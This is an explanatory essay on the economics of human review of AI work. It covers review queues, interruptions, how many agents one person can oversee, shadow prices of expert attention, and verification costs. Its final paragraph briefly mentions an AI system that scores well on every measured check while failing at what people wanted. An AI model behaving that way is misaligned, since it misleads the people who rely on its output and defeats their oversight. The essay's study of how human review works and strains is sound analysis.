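A second reviewer at the claims office, working from the same line, would cut the mean wait from 54 minutes to about 1.5. The reviewer would cost an extra $60 an hour, or $6.67 a draft, and save 52.5 minutes of waiting per draft, so the hire is worth the money if an hour's delay costs more than about $7.60 a draft. A claimant holding on the phone loses $27.20 an hour at the official rate for waiting time, well above that break-even. A claimant who expects an email in a day or two probably loses less than $7.60. The second reviewer would also leave almost no drafts in line at 5 p.m., so the break-even falls to about $2.50 an hour if overnight hours count.

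Two reviewers at this office would each be busy only 45% of the time. If they could do other useful work between drafts, the hire would cost less than $6.67 a draft, though time lost in switching between tasks would reduce the saving.

Pooling reviewers shortens the wait without adding to wages. Suppose two identical offices each have one reviewer and a mean wait of 54 minutes. If they merge their lines, so that the next free reviewer takes the next draft, the mean wait falls to 26 minutes, although both reviewers are as busy as before. The wait falls because a shared line prevents one reviewer from being idle while the other has a backlog. Merging five such offices would reduce the mean wait to 9 minutes, and merging ten would reduce it to 4.

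Pooling can slow reviews, because a reviewer who knows one region's policies may need longer for another's. At 90% utilization, there is little spare capacity to absorb the extra time. In the two-office pool, about 18 extra seconds per review would cancel the whole gain from pooling, and 36 extra seconds would push the mean wait past five hours.

### Priority rules

Priority rules change who waits without reducing the average wait. Suppose one claim in nine is urgent and the reviewer always takes urgent claims next, without interrupting a review already under way. Urgent claims then wait 6 minutes on average and the rest wait 60, so the average over all claims is still 54 minutes. The rule helps if delay harms a few claims much more than the others, but it stops working if everybody learns to mark their claims as urgent.

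Taking the shortest reviews first reduces the average wait. In the office where reviews take either 2 or 10 minutes, it cuts the mean from 39 minutes to 25, with short claims waiting about 5 minutes and long ones about 46. Long reviews are often the difficult ones, so this rule delays the claims that most need a person's judgment. The rule also works only if someone knows in advance which reviews will be short.

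### Gating fewer items

Letting some drafts through without review shortens the line faster than it reduces safety, at least at first. If the claims office randomly exempted one draft in nine, the reviewer would receive 8 drafts an hour and the mean wait would drop from 54 minutes to 24. The exempted drafts would let through about one extra error every ten days, at an average cost of $96 a day. Claims would spend a combined 39 fewer hours in line each day. Each hour saved would cost about $2.45, a third of what it would cost with a second reviewer.

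Further exemptions save less time. Going from 8 drafts an hour to 7 costs another $96 a day but shortens the mean wait by only 10 minutes. An office that picked out its safest drafts to exempt would miss fewer errors than one that exempted drafts at random. The insurance deployment that Pan and colleagues studied used a confidence score to do this and a random sample to check that the score still worked.

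A company can exempt some changes from human review and reverse that decision later. The company that He and colleagues studied began approving some pull requests automatically late in the period, but half of all pull requests were already getting a human approval without any comment. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and track the code that nobody has read.

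### Capping what comes in

When anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting nearly free, adding reviewers may not be enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where submissions can grow by a percentage each year while staff grows by a roughly constant number. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones.

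The proposal has three parts. A score estimates how much work a submission will take from things a clerk can count, such as claims, pages and references, without judging the content. A cap limits the hours reviewers spend, for example to 100 a week across the office. Submissions that exceed the score threshold or the submitter's allowance require a verified person to spend time. In the illustration, that person sits in an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold requires 16 hours. Naito uses the waiting room only to show that such a requirement is possible and does not recommend it.

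A cap of this kind guarantees that reviewers have time to read what reaches them, but the backlog still grows if more work comes in than the cap allows. The institution then has to turn submissions away, hold a lottery or let people wait. In Naito's simulation, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. The result rests on assumed parameters, since nobody has tried the scheme, and the advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to game the score within about six years. Most of the lasting benefit came from limiting the number of submissions per person. The preprint server arXiv introduced such a limit in 2026, accepting only two submissions a month from each person.

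Caps work poorly for the claims office because an insurer has to decide every valid claim. Slowing the AI system would keep drafts from piling up, but customers would wait just as long because their claims would sit undrafted.

Software projects can refuse work, but they have started to set conditions for submissions instead. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. Most did not reject AI-written pull requests outright but wanted a limited scope, a stated reason for the change, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Where these were missing, respondents described postponing the work, passing it to someone else or rejecting it. These are self-reports, and records of actual decisions might differ. The conditions move some of the explanation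 and testing from the reviewer back to the submitter, which shortens the review time S in the queueing formula and also reduces arrivals.

Entry conditions disadvantage newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that projects merged an 18% smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests than they would have without AI-generated contributions. Some of the rejected work was presumably poor, but some may have come from people who would have become regular contributors and eventually reviewers.

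## Interruptions and how many agents one person can oversee

The queueing figures are calculated as if a reviewer who finishes one draft starts the next at full speed. Many reviewers also have another job, and every request interrupts it. The time and accuracy they lose by switching between the two is the switching cost.

Suppose an agent asks a programmer for permission to run a command. The programmer notices after four minutes (waiting time), reads and approves the request in 20 seconds (review time), and then needs two minutes to remember what they had been doing (switching time). A log of the gate would record the wait and the review but not the switching time, which lengthens the programmer's other task. The log also would not include any mistakes the programmer makes on returning to that task.

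### What the 23-minute figure measured

Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine, told Gallup in an interview that workers resumed most interrupted work the same day, after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average. They usually did about two other tasks in between. This seems to be the source of the common claim that it takes about 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption, but the figure measures how long people stayed away from a task. Mark considered that time "not so long".

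*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a published field study, has similar numbers and more detail. It followed 24 managers, analysts and developers at a company that provided technology and accounting services to bond managers. An observer timed what each person did, to the second, for about three days. The researchers grouped these activities into "working spheres", which are projects or smaller jobs, each with its own purpose, people and deadline.

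People spent about 11 minutes in one sphere before they switched or were interrupted. They returned to 77% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. They spent most of that time working in other spheres, 2.26 on average, and some of that work was more urgent. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so a few very long gaps raised the average and the typical gap was probably much shorter. Workers caused about half of the interruptions themselves.

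Reviewers can't be losing 23 minutes to every approval, because a claims reviewer who handled 72 drafts in an eight-hour day would then lose more than 27 hours.

Interruptions did make it harder to return to a task, although the study could not measure the effect in minutes. One worker described forgetting what they had been testing and repeating the test. Workers found interruptions about their current job useful and those about a different job disruptive. They also relied on small cues, such as a cursor blinking at the end of a half-typed sentence, which are easy to lose once other windows are open. An approval request that covers the programmer's screen could hide the same cues.

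### Interrupted work in the laboratory

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, measured the effect of interruptions on 48 people, mostly German university students, who played a manager answering staff emails. Everyone did three rounds of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. In the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question, either on the same subject as the emails or on something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. The researchers subtracted the time spent on the supervisor's questions from the time each round took.

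| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer 12 emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In a study by Mark and colleagues, interrupted people finished about 10% sooner and made no more errors. Their emails were slightly shorter, which accounts for some of the time saved, and the researchers think they hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. The interrupted people also felt more stressed and frustrated after only 20 minutes. An office that measured only time and errors would miss this and conclude that interruptions were harmless, or even helpful.

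That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to more complicated work. Each email took less than two minutes, so people had little to forget, and the errors were mostly typing mistakes rather than bad decisions. The experiment was also too short to show whether anyone could keep up the faster pace all day.

Other work suggests that interruptions can reduce accuracy even when they take almost no time. In a 2014 experiment by Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zachary Hambrick, people had to keep their place in a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Clicking "approve" on a permission prompt takes about as long as these interruptions did.

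### Batching at the claims office

The evidence gives no standard figure for the time lost in switching tasks, so the claims office has to assume one. Suppose the reviewer also answers customers' messages, returns to the messages after every draft, and loses two minutes each time.

A review then takes 8 minutes of paid time and costs $8 instead of $6. The reviewer can handle only 7.5 drafts an hour, but 9 arrive. The backlog grows by 12 drafts a day and reaches a full day's work after a five-day week.

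The reviewer could instead let drafts collect and review them together, losing the two minutes once per batch. The table assumes that drafts arrive at regular intervals.

| Drafts in a batch | Switching cost per draft | Cost of a review | Share of the day needed | Average wait for the batch to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | $8.00 | 120% | none |
| 3 | 40 seconds | $6.67 | 100% | 7 minutes |
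| 6 | 20 seconds | $6.33 | 95% | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10 seconds | $6.17 | 92.5% | 37 minutes |
| 24 | 5 seconds | $6.08 | 91% | 77 minutes |

Batches of 12 almost eliminate the time lost to switching, but the average draft waits 37 minutes for the batch to fill and another 35 while the reviewer gets started and works through the drafts ahead of it. Irregular arrivals would add to this 72-minute wait. The wait doesn't delay the customer's payment if the office pays all its claims at 5 p.m. and the batch is done by then.

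The reviewer doesn't need a fixed batch size. At the office's ordinary load, nine in ten drafts arrive while the reviewer is busy with another, so a reviewer who returned to the messages only when no drafts were waiting would seldom lose the two minutes. The backlog in this example comes mostly from returning to the messages after every draft.

Batching works better for reviewing finished work, which can wait, than for per-action gates, which hold up the agent. Reviewers may also miss more problems in long batches as the task becomes repetitive.

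### Fan-out

When an agent works for long stretches without help, one person can oversee several at once. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can run at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

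fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent works for 27 minutes between stops and needs 3 minutes of a person's attention at each stop. It takes up 3 minutes in every 30, or a tenth of the person's time, so the person could run ten agents.

Review takes longer than drafting at the claims office. If the AI system couldn't start a new draft until the reviewer had approved the last one, its neglect time would be 2 minutes and its interaction time 6 minutes. Fan-out would be (2 + 6) / 6, or 1.33. A second copy of the system would be idle much of the time, and a third would add nothing.

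By the same formula, faster agents may not help a busy person. In the coding example, ten agents fully occupy one person, who handles 20 stops an hour. If the agents became four times as fast, each would stop after 6 minutes and 45 seconds, and fan-out would fall to 3.25. The person would still handle 20 stops an hour, so the same amount of work would get done. Output rises only if the agents do more between stops or need less attention at each one.

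Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* reports a similar effect with simulated robots searching a maze. Making one type of robot five times as fast cut the average number that a person kept moving from 4.4 to 1.6. Multiplying that number by the robots' speed suggests that the team covered only about 1.8 times as much ground.

### Why people fall short of the formula

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. They also set nearby goals because they didn't trust the robot to find its own way, and they kept watching robots that needed no help.

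Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the average time a robot stayed active between commands. They also counted how many of 18 available robots each person kept moving. They ran the tests as races with cash prizes because some earlier participants had made little effort.

| Robot | Average number kept moving, 35% obstacles | Average number kept moving, 22% obstacles |
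|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People kept more robots moving when the robots were more capable or the maze was easier. A smaller screen that forced them to scroll reduced the number of planning robots they kept moving in the harder maze from 5.1 to 4.0.

The attention each robot needs also varies. In the test of faster robots, the calculated effort per robot was about 40% higher when people kept 4.4 moving than when they kept 1.6 moving. With more robots, a person spends longer working out which one needs help and what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that picking up the context of each robot is the largest limit on fan-out, however capable robots become. Better models don't necessarily reduce the effort of switching between robots.

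People also fail to notice that a machine has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, and added this delay to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in line while the operator dealt with another, and 264 seconds for the operator to realize that it needed attention. Dealing with the problem took only 82 seconds.

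Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. It was largest with a version that recommended changes to the schedule, because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

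The same correction lowers fan-out in the coding example from 10 to 4 (27 / 9 + 1) if each stop also involves two minutes of reorientation and the agent sits unnoticed for four minutes on average. The formula is crude because it counts the four unnoticed minutes as time spent on that agent, when the person may have been busy with another. Cummings and Mitchell offer it only as an upper limit, and only three people used each version of the software.

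They also tried to isolate switching cost but could not, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator had understood its situation. Logs of AI review also don't record when the reviewer has understood what they are reviewing.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and the claims reviewer is busy 90% of the time.

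### People running several AI agents

The best figures on people running several AI agents come from METR, which used seven staff members' Claude Code transcripts to estimate how much time each person saved. METR also calculated the average number of main agents each person had running while at least one was active.

| Staff member | Main agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Estimated time savings |
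|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 times |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 times |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 times |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 times |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 times |

Among the seven people, those who ran more agents saved more time, but this is only an association. Part of the association comes from the method, since a second agent running in the same ten minutes adds to the estimated output without adding to the time spent. Staff member A also used Claude Code for far more hours than anyone else and may have had work that suited it better.

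Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open but averaged 2.3 main agents at work. They began by writing detailed plans and instructions for checking the result, which sometimes let an agent run for one to three hours. If an agent ran for an hour and then needed ten minutes of attention, the original formula would give a fan-out of 7. The average also covers many shorter runs, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the robot studies. Keeping an agent busy takes far more attention than leaving a session open.

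METR now thinks that its 2025 trial, in which developers worked on one task at a time, may understate how much AI helps people who run several agents. Neither study measured strain. The email experiment suggests that they should have, because people who switch constantly can keep up their output for a while but become more stressed.

### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have the largest operations in which a few people support many machines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles.

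Not every vehicle is on the road at once, so the number of moving vehicles per assistant is lower. Waymo's fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If the vehicles averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 would be moving at any moment, or about 23 for each assistant. Each hour of driving could then use at most about 2.6 minutes of an assistant's time, even if the assistants were never idle. The actual time is presumably lower, because Waymo needs spare staff for busy periods, and the 70 assistants include specialists who handle collisions and talk to the police.

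*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to say how often their vehicles request help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a high ratio of vehicles to operators means that requests are rare or that they are very short.

Waymo's ratio is also weak evidence about approval gates, because its vehicles don't stop and wait for a person's approval. They keep driving themselves, request advice when a situation is unclear, and can reject it. Waymo told the senator that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Assistants work from a shared pool and don't watch particular vehicles, so Waymo gets the advantage of a single line and assistants don't have to notice problems themselves. But a vehicle can still follow bad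 advice. The senator's report describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

Regulators can also set how many agents one person oversees. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule.

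The companies also differ in how much rest they give these workers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, assigns its workers 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility gives its workers a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, as well as lunch, according to its letter to the senator. The claims office's reviewer could not take breaks that often and finish the day's 72 drafts, which take 432 minutes, because five such breaks would leave only 430 minutes in an eight-hour day.

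## Opportunity cost and the price of scarce expert attention

If the claims reviewer took regular breaks and left one draft unread, a labor account would show a saving of $6, but the office would miss whatever the review would have caught. A minute of a reviewer's time can be worth more or less than the office pays for it, so using the wage to estimate the cost of an approval gate can understate or overstate it.

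### Why the wage can mislead

The opportunity cost of a review is the value of the best other use of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer would otherwise have nothing to do, a six-minute review costs nothing extra, because the office pays for that time anyway. If the reviewer would otherwise catch $30 worth of errors in another document, the same review has an opportunity cost of $30.

The shadow price is the value of one more minute of a fully booked reviewer's time. Economists call it a price because it guides decisions as a price does, although nobody pays it.

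In a textbook labor market, the shadow price and the wage end up equal because an employer keeps hiring until another hour of work is worth no more than the wage. Real employers often can't do this because they mostly hire whole people rather than extra hours, a specialist can take months to find and years to train, and the budget may already be fixed for the year.

### Deriving the shadow price

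Suppose several items are waiting for review. Reviewing item 1 avoids an average loss of b₁ and takes t₁ minutes, item 2 avoids b₂ and takes t₂, and so on. The reviewer has T minutes. Let x be 1 for an item that gets a review and 0 for one that doesn't. The office wants to make the avoided loss

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

as large as possible, while the minutes used, t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + …, stay within T.

The standard method, due to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the time limit with a charge of p dollars for every minute used. The office then maximizes

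b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + p × (T − t₁x₁ − t₂x₂ − …)

which rearranges to

p × T + x₁(b₁ − p × t₁) + x₂(b₂ − p × t₂) + …

Each item can now be judged separately. It is worth reviewing if b / t, the loss avoided per minute, is greater than p. The right value of p is the one at which the chosen reviews just fill the day. If all the reviews fit with time to spare, p is zero.

The charge p is the Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. Raising T by one minute raises the best achievable total by p.

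This implies reviewing items in order of loss avoided per minute of review until time runs out. The riskiest or most valuable items may not come first, since one of them could take an hour to check. This order avoids the most loss if the reviewer can stop partway through the last item. If every review must be completed, a few minutes may go unused at the end of the day, or a shorter review may make better use of them.

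### The reviewer's day

With the claims office's figures, reviewing a draft takes 6 minutes and avoids an average of $12 in losses (2% × 60% × $1,000), or $2 a minute. Reviewing all 72 drafts leaves 48 minutes of the 480-minute day unused, so another minute of review time would be worth nothing.

Suppose the AI system also drafts 20 contracts a day with repair firms. An error in a contract costs $5,000, so at the same error and detection rates, a 12-minute review avoids $60, or $5 a minute. Reviewing the contracts therefore comes first and takes 240 minutes. The remaining 240 minutes are enough for 40 of the other drafts, and 32 go out unread. An extra minute of review would go to one of those 32, so it is worth $2, twice the wage.

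The table adds two variations, one with contracts that matter little and one with more contracts than the reviewer can read.

| Work waiting | What gets reviewed | Loss avoided in a day | Value of one more minute | Opportunity cost of a 6-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 drafts | All 72 drafts | $864 | $0 | $0 |
| 72 drafts, 20 contracts worth $6 each | 72 drafts, 4 contracts | $888 | $0.50 | $3 |
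| 72 drafts, 20 contracts worth $60 each | 20 contracts, 40 drafts | $1,680 | $2 | $12 |
| 72 drafts, 50 contracts worth $60 each | 40 contracts | $2,400 | $5 | $30 |

In every row, the wage bill is $480 and each draft review costs $6 in labor. In the last row, reviewing a draft would avoid $12 of loss but use time that could avoid $30 of loss on contracts.

The order of review matters too. In the third row, a reviewer who finished all the claims before opening a contract would have time for only four contracts and would avoid $1,104 instead of $1,680.

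A shadow price above the wage doesn't always justify another full-time hire. In the third row, the shadow price stays at $2 a minute for only the next 192 minutes of review, then drops back to zero. A second full-time reviewer would cost $480 a day but would have only the 32 unread drafts to work on, worth $384. Paying someone for half a day, at $240, would be worthwhile.

A reviewer who knows that a minute is worth about $2 can also judge each item as it arrives during the day, before knowing what else will come in.

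### Why a long queue lowers scrutiny

Drafts also differ in risk, and the reviewer can often tell something from a quick look. Bartolucci and Vivo, whose queue model showed how AI can lengthen a line, apply the same reasoning to each draft. Their rule has the same form as Lijo's rule for checking time. Drafts go unchecked if their risk of error is below

q* = θ / (f × K)

and above that point checking time grows with the logarithm of the risk. Here θ (theta) is the price of a minute of the reviewer's time, K is the loss if the error escapes, and f is the rate at which checking finds errors (one divided by Lijo's κ).

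Unlike in an ordinary checking rule, the price θ depends on how many drafts are waiting. A minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so the price rises as the line grows. The price also determines how long the reviewer checks, which in turn affects the length of the line. The model therefore solves for a price at which the price, checking time and line length are consistent with one another.

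Bartolucci and Vivo's example compares two workflows that each receive 0.75 tasks an hour and differ only in how common risky drafts are. The checking times below follow from their formula.

| | Ordinary mix of drafts | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the reviewer's time (model units) | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Risk below which drafts go unchecked | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Average human time per task, with rework | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
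| Average wait | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Checking time for a draft with a 30% risk | 31 minutes | none |
| Checking time for a draft with a 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

Riskier drafts need more checking and cause more rework, so the queue grows and the price of attention triples. The reviewer then skips a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong, which would have received half an hour of review in the other workflow. Drafts that are checked still have a 32.9% chance of an error afterwards, up from 10.6%. Scrutiny therefore falls when risky drafts are most common. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often bring harder cases too, which would strengthen the effect. The price isn't guaranteed to rise in every version of the model, and the example's figures are illustrative.

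The same reasoning gives a value to the claims reviewer's 48 spare minutes, which keep the line short. At 90% utilization, each extra minute on a draft adds about 90 minutes of total waiting across the drafts behind it. If an hour's delay costs $1 a claim, that extra minute costs $1.50. At that price, the formula gives a check of 4.7 minutes a draft instead of 6, but shorter checks would shorten the line and lower the price. The check time and the price are consistent with each other at about 5.9 minutes a draft and $1.23 a minute.

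The formula also casts doubt on leaving 32 drafts unread in the example with 20 valuable contracts, because all the drafts look equally risky and a reviewer finds the most errors in the first minutes of a check. Spreading the remaining 240 minutes over all 72 drafts, at 3 minutes and 20 seconds each, would raise the avoided loss on drafts from $480 to about $575. This holds only if the detection curve is right. A reviewer who has to read the file for four minutes before being able to spot any error would catch nothing in checks this short.

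### Is the neglect a bias?

Research on automation has long described similar behavior as a human failing. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that complacency about automated systems gets worse as workload increases. In the queue model, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would check less when other work is waiting, because that work matters too.

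That defense, like Lijo's model, assumes that the reviewer weighs the whole loss from a missed error. In most offices, the reviewer sees the queue and the manager asks about it, while the errors turn up months later in another department. The reviewer also has to judge the risk correctly from a quick look, which is hard when AI drafts are fluent whether or not they are right.

Skipping some drafts can be sensible for reviewers, who take the number of staff as given, but the employer may still be making a mistake by not hiring more. If reviewers are skipping drafts with a 30% risk of error, an extra reviewer is probably worth hiring.

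An office can partly tell the two explanations apart by looking at quiet days. If reviewers skip drafts because the queue is busy, they should skip the safer ones, and stop skipping when the queue clears. If they skip just as many with an hour to spare, the queue isn't the reason. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the extra pull requests went without careful review, but the published figures don't show whether the reviewers chose the right changes to skip.

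A fixed threshold is also vulnerable when someone wants errors to get through. A fraudster who learns which claims go unread can make a claim look just safe enough to avoid review. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest checking some low-risk items at random in such settings, which takes time that reviewers would spend on other items under a fixed threshold.

### Knowing which cases need a person

Skipping safe drafts works only if something separates them from dangerous ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the company Scale AI, tested whether AI agents' own stated confidence can do this. Sixteen agents each answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave one of four verdicts and a confidence percentage. Answers above a confidence threshold counted as accepted,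 and the rest went to a clinician, whom the study assumed to be right 90% of the time. The reliability of the whole system is then

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × 90%

The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the combined system was right at least 76% of the time, with 95% confidence.

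| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| How often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (50% is chance) | 60% | 68% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

These two models would look the same on a leaderboard, but one needed a third more human review to meet the same standard because its confidence was a poorer guide to its own mistakes. Both met the minimum, but Sonnet 5 ended up somewhat more reliable.

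The value of this difference depends on the shadow price. In 1,000 cases, Sonnet 5 needs 96 fewer reviews. If each took 6 minutes, that would save 576 minutes, worth $576 at the claims reviewer's wage and $1,152 at $2 a minute. The saved time would be worth nothing to an office whose reviewers have time to spare.

The exact percentages are sensitive to how many confidence levels a model uses. Some models use only a few, so their thresholds move in large jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could meet the standard only by sending every case to a clinician.

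The 90% accuracy figure for clinicians is an assumption, and it caps the result because review cannot make the system more reliable than its reviewers. To reach a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than nine in ten cases to a person. If clinicians were right only 80% of the time, GPT-5.4's threshold would not have passed even at 76%. Sonnet 5's threshold would still have passed if clinicians were right 68% of the time.

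### Which expert should take which case

An office with several reviewers also has to decide who reads what. Giving each case to the person most likely to get it right can overload the best reviewer and waste their skill on cases that others could handle.

Suppose reviewer A catches 90% of errors in medical claims and 80% in property claims, while reviewer B catches 80% and 40%. If there is one claim of each type, each reviewer can take only one, and an error costs the same in either, A should take the property claim. The pair's detection rates then add up to 160%, compared with 130% the other way round. Putting A on the medical claim has a high opportunity cost because B is much worse at property claims.

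*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that does this for larger teams. One model estimates how likely each case is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each expert is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, without exceeding any expert's workload limit. DeCCaF needs only one expert's decision on each past case, whereas earlier methods needed every expert's opinion on every case, which few companies have.

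The test split alerts about bank account applications roughly evenly among nine simulated fraud analysts and an automatic classifier. Missing a fraud counted as a cost of 1, and rejecting an honest applicant as 0.057 in the main setting. With the smaller of two alert volumes, the average cost per 100 cases was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with a rival method that gave each case to the best analyst who still had room, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Across six settings, Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the rival method in five settings but no better than random assignment in the sixth, where rejecting an honest applicant had the lowest cost.

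The analysts were simulated, with error rates set by a formula, so the study doesn't show how well the method would predict real people. The method could also harm the people it assigns cases to, because if the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their record will look worse than a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those, which would also show whether anyone's accuracy had changed.

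### Dividing a budget between people and AI

An employer can also change how many reviewers it has. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models a software company that divides a fixed monthly budget between engineers and AI tokens. Output depends on the number of engineers, N, and the tokens each one uses, T:

output = A × N^(α+β) × T^β × e^(−λT)

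In the paper's formula, A measures how well the company's code and tools are organized, α and β measure how strongly output responds to labor and to tokens, and λ measures how quickly the work of checking AI output reduces its benefit (here λ isn't an arrival rate). Adding tokens raises output until T, the number of tokens per engineer per month, reaches β/λ. Beyond that point, each engineer spends so much time reviewing that total output falls, even if tokens are free. With the paper's illustrative values, output peaks at 50 million tokens per engineer per month. By the same formula, it is about 7% lower at 25 million tokens and 12% lower at 100 million.

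This problem also has a Lagrange multiplier, the extra output from one more dollar of budget. At the best split, the last dollar spent on engineers adds as much output as the last dollar spent on tokens. Because tokens cost money, the best amount to use is always below the 50 million peak.

A company that wants to stay within budget has to hold back some money in case token use jumps, and each new engineer adds to that reserve. More volatile use therefore makes hiring more expensive, so the company in the model does best with fewer engineers and more tokens for each. This result assumes that the size of the jumps doesn't depend on how many tokens the company plans to use. If jumps grow in proportion to planned use, Montes de Oca finds that more volatility leads to fewer tokens per engineer and almost no change in headcount. Company usage records could show which assumption is more accurate.

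For most companies the question may not matter yet. The paper's main example assumes a price of $300 per million tokens, but the paper puts typical spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month, or 1% to 2% of what an engineer costs. The model treats engineers as interchangeable and leaves out shared review queues, so it can't represent a company whose bottleneck is two senior reviewers.

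### Will checking become the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that something like the claims office's problem will spread through the economy. As AI makes work cheap to produce, they expect human capacity to verify that work to become the main limit on growth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

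Few people would dispute that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. At the claims office, cheaper drafting would bring in more contracts, and an increase from 20 to 50 a day raised the value of a reviewer's minute from $2 to $5.

The argument then needs the cost of checking to fall much more slowly. Catalini and colleagues write it as

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

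The feedback delay is the time until the outcome is known, which is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment. Experienced people can check faster because they can often foresee the outcome, but their pay may rise faster than their speed. If speed rises in proportion to experience and pay rises with its square, someone with twice the experience checks twice as fast at four times the wage, so each check costs twice as much.

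The delay is a doubtful part of this formula. A lawyer may read a contract in 12 minutes and learn two years later whether it was sound, but the client doesn't pay for two years of attention. Catalini and colleagues say the client is paying the lawyer to take responsibility until then. An insurer can spread the cost of that responsibility over thousands of contracts, so it needn't grow in proportion to the delay.

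The formula also omits the AI system's error rate. Reviewing a claims draft saves $12 on average if 2% of drafts are wrong, but only $3 if 0.5% are, which is less than the reviewer's wage for the time. If AI becomes more reliable quickly enough, the demand for checking could fall even as output grows. Catalini and colleagues worry about a kind of error that this calculation misses, in which an AI system scores well on everything people measure but fails at what they wanted. People can find such errors only by looking closely at the work.

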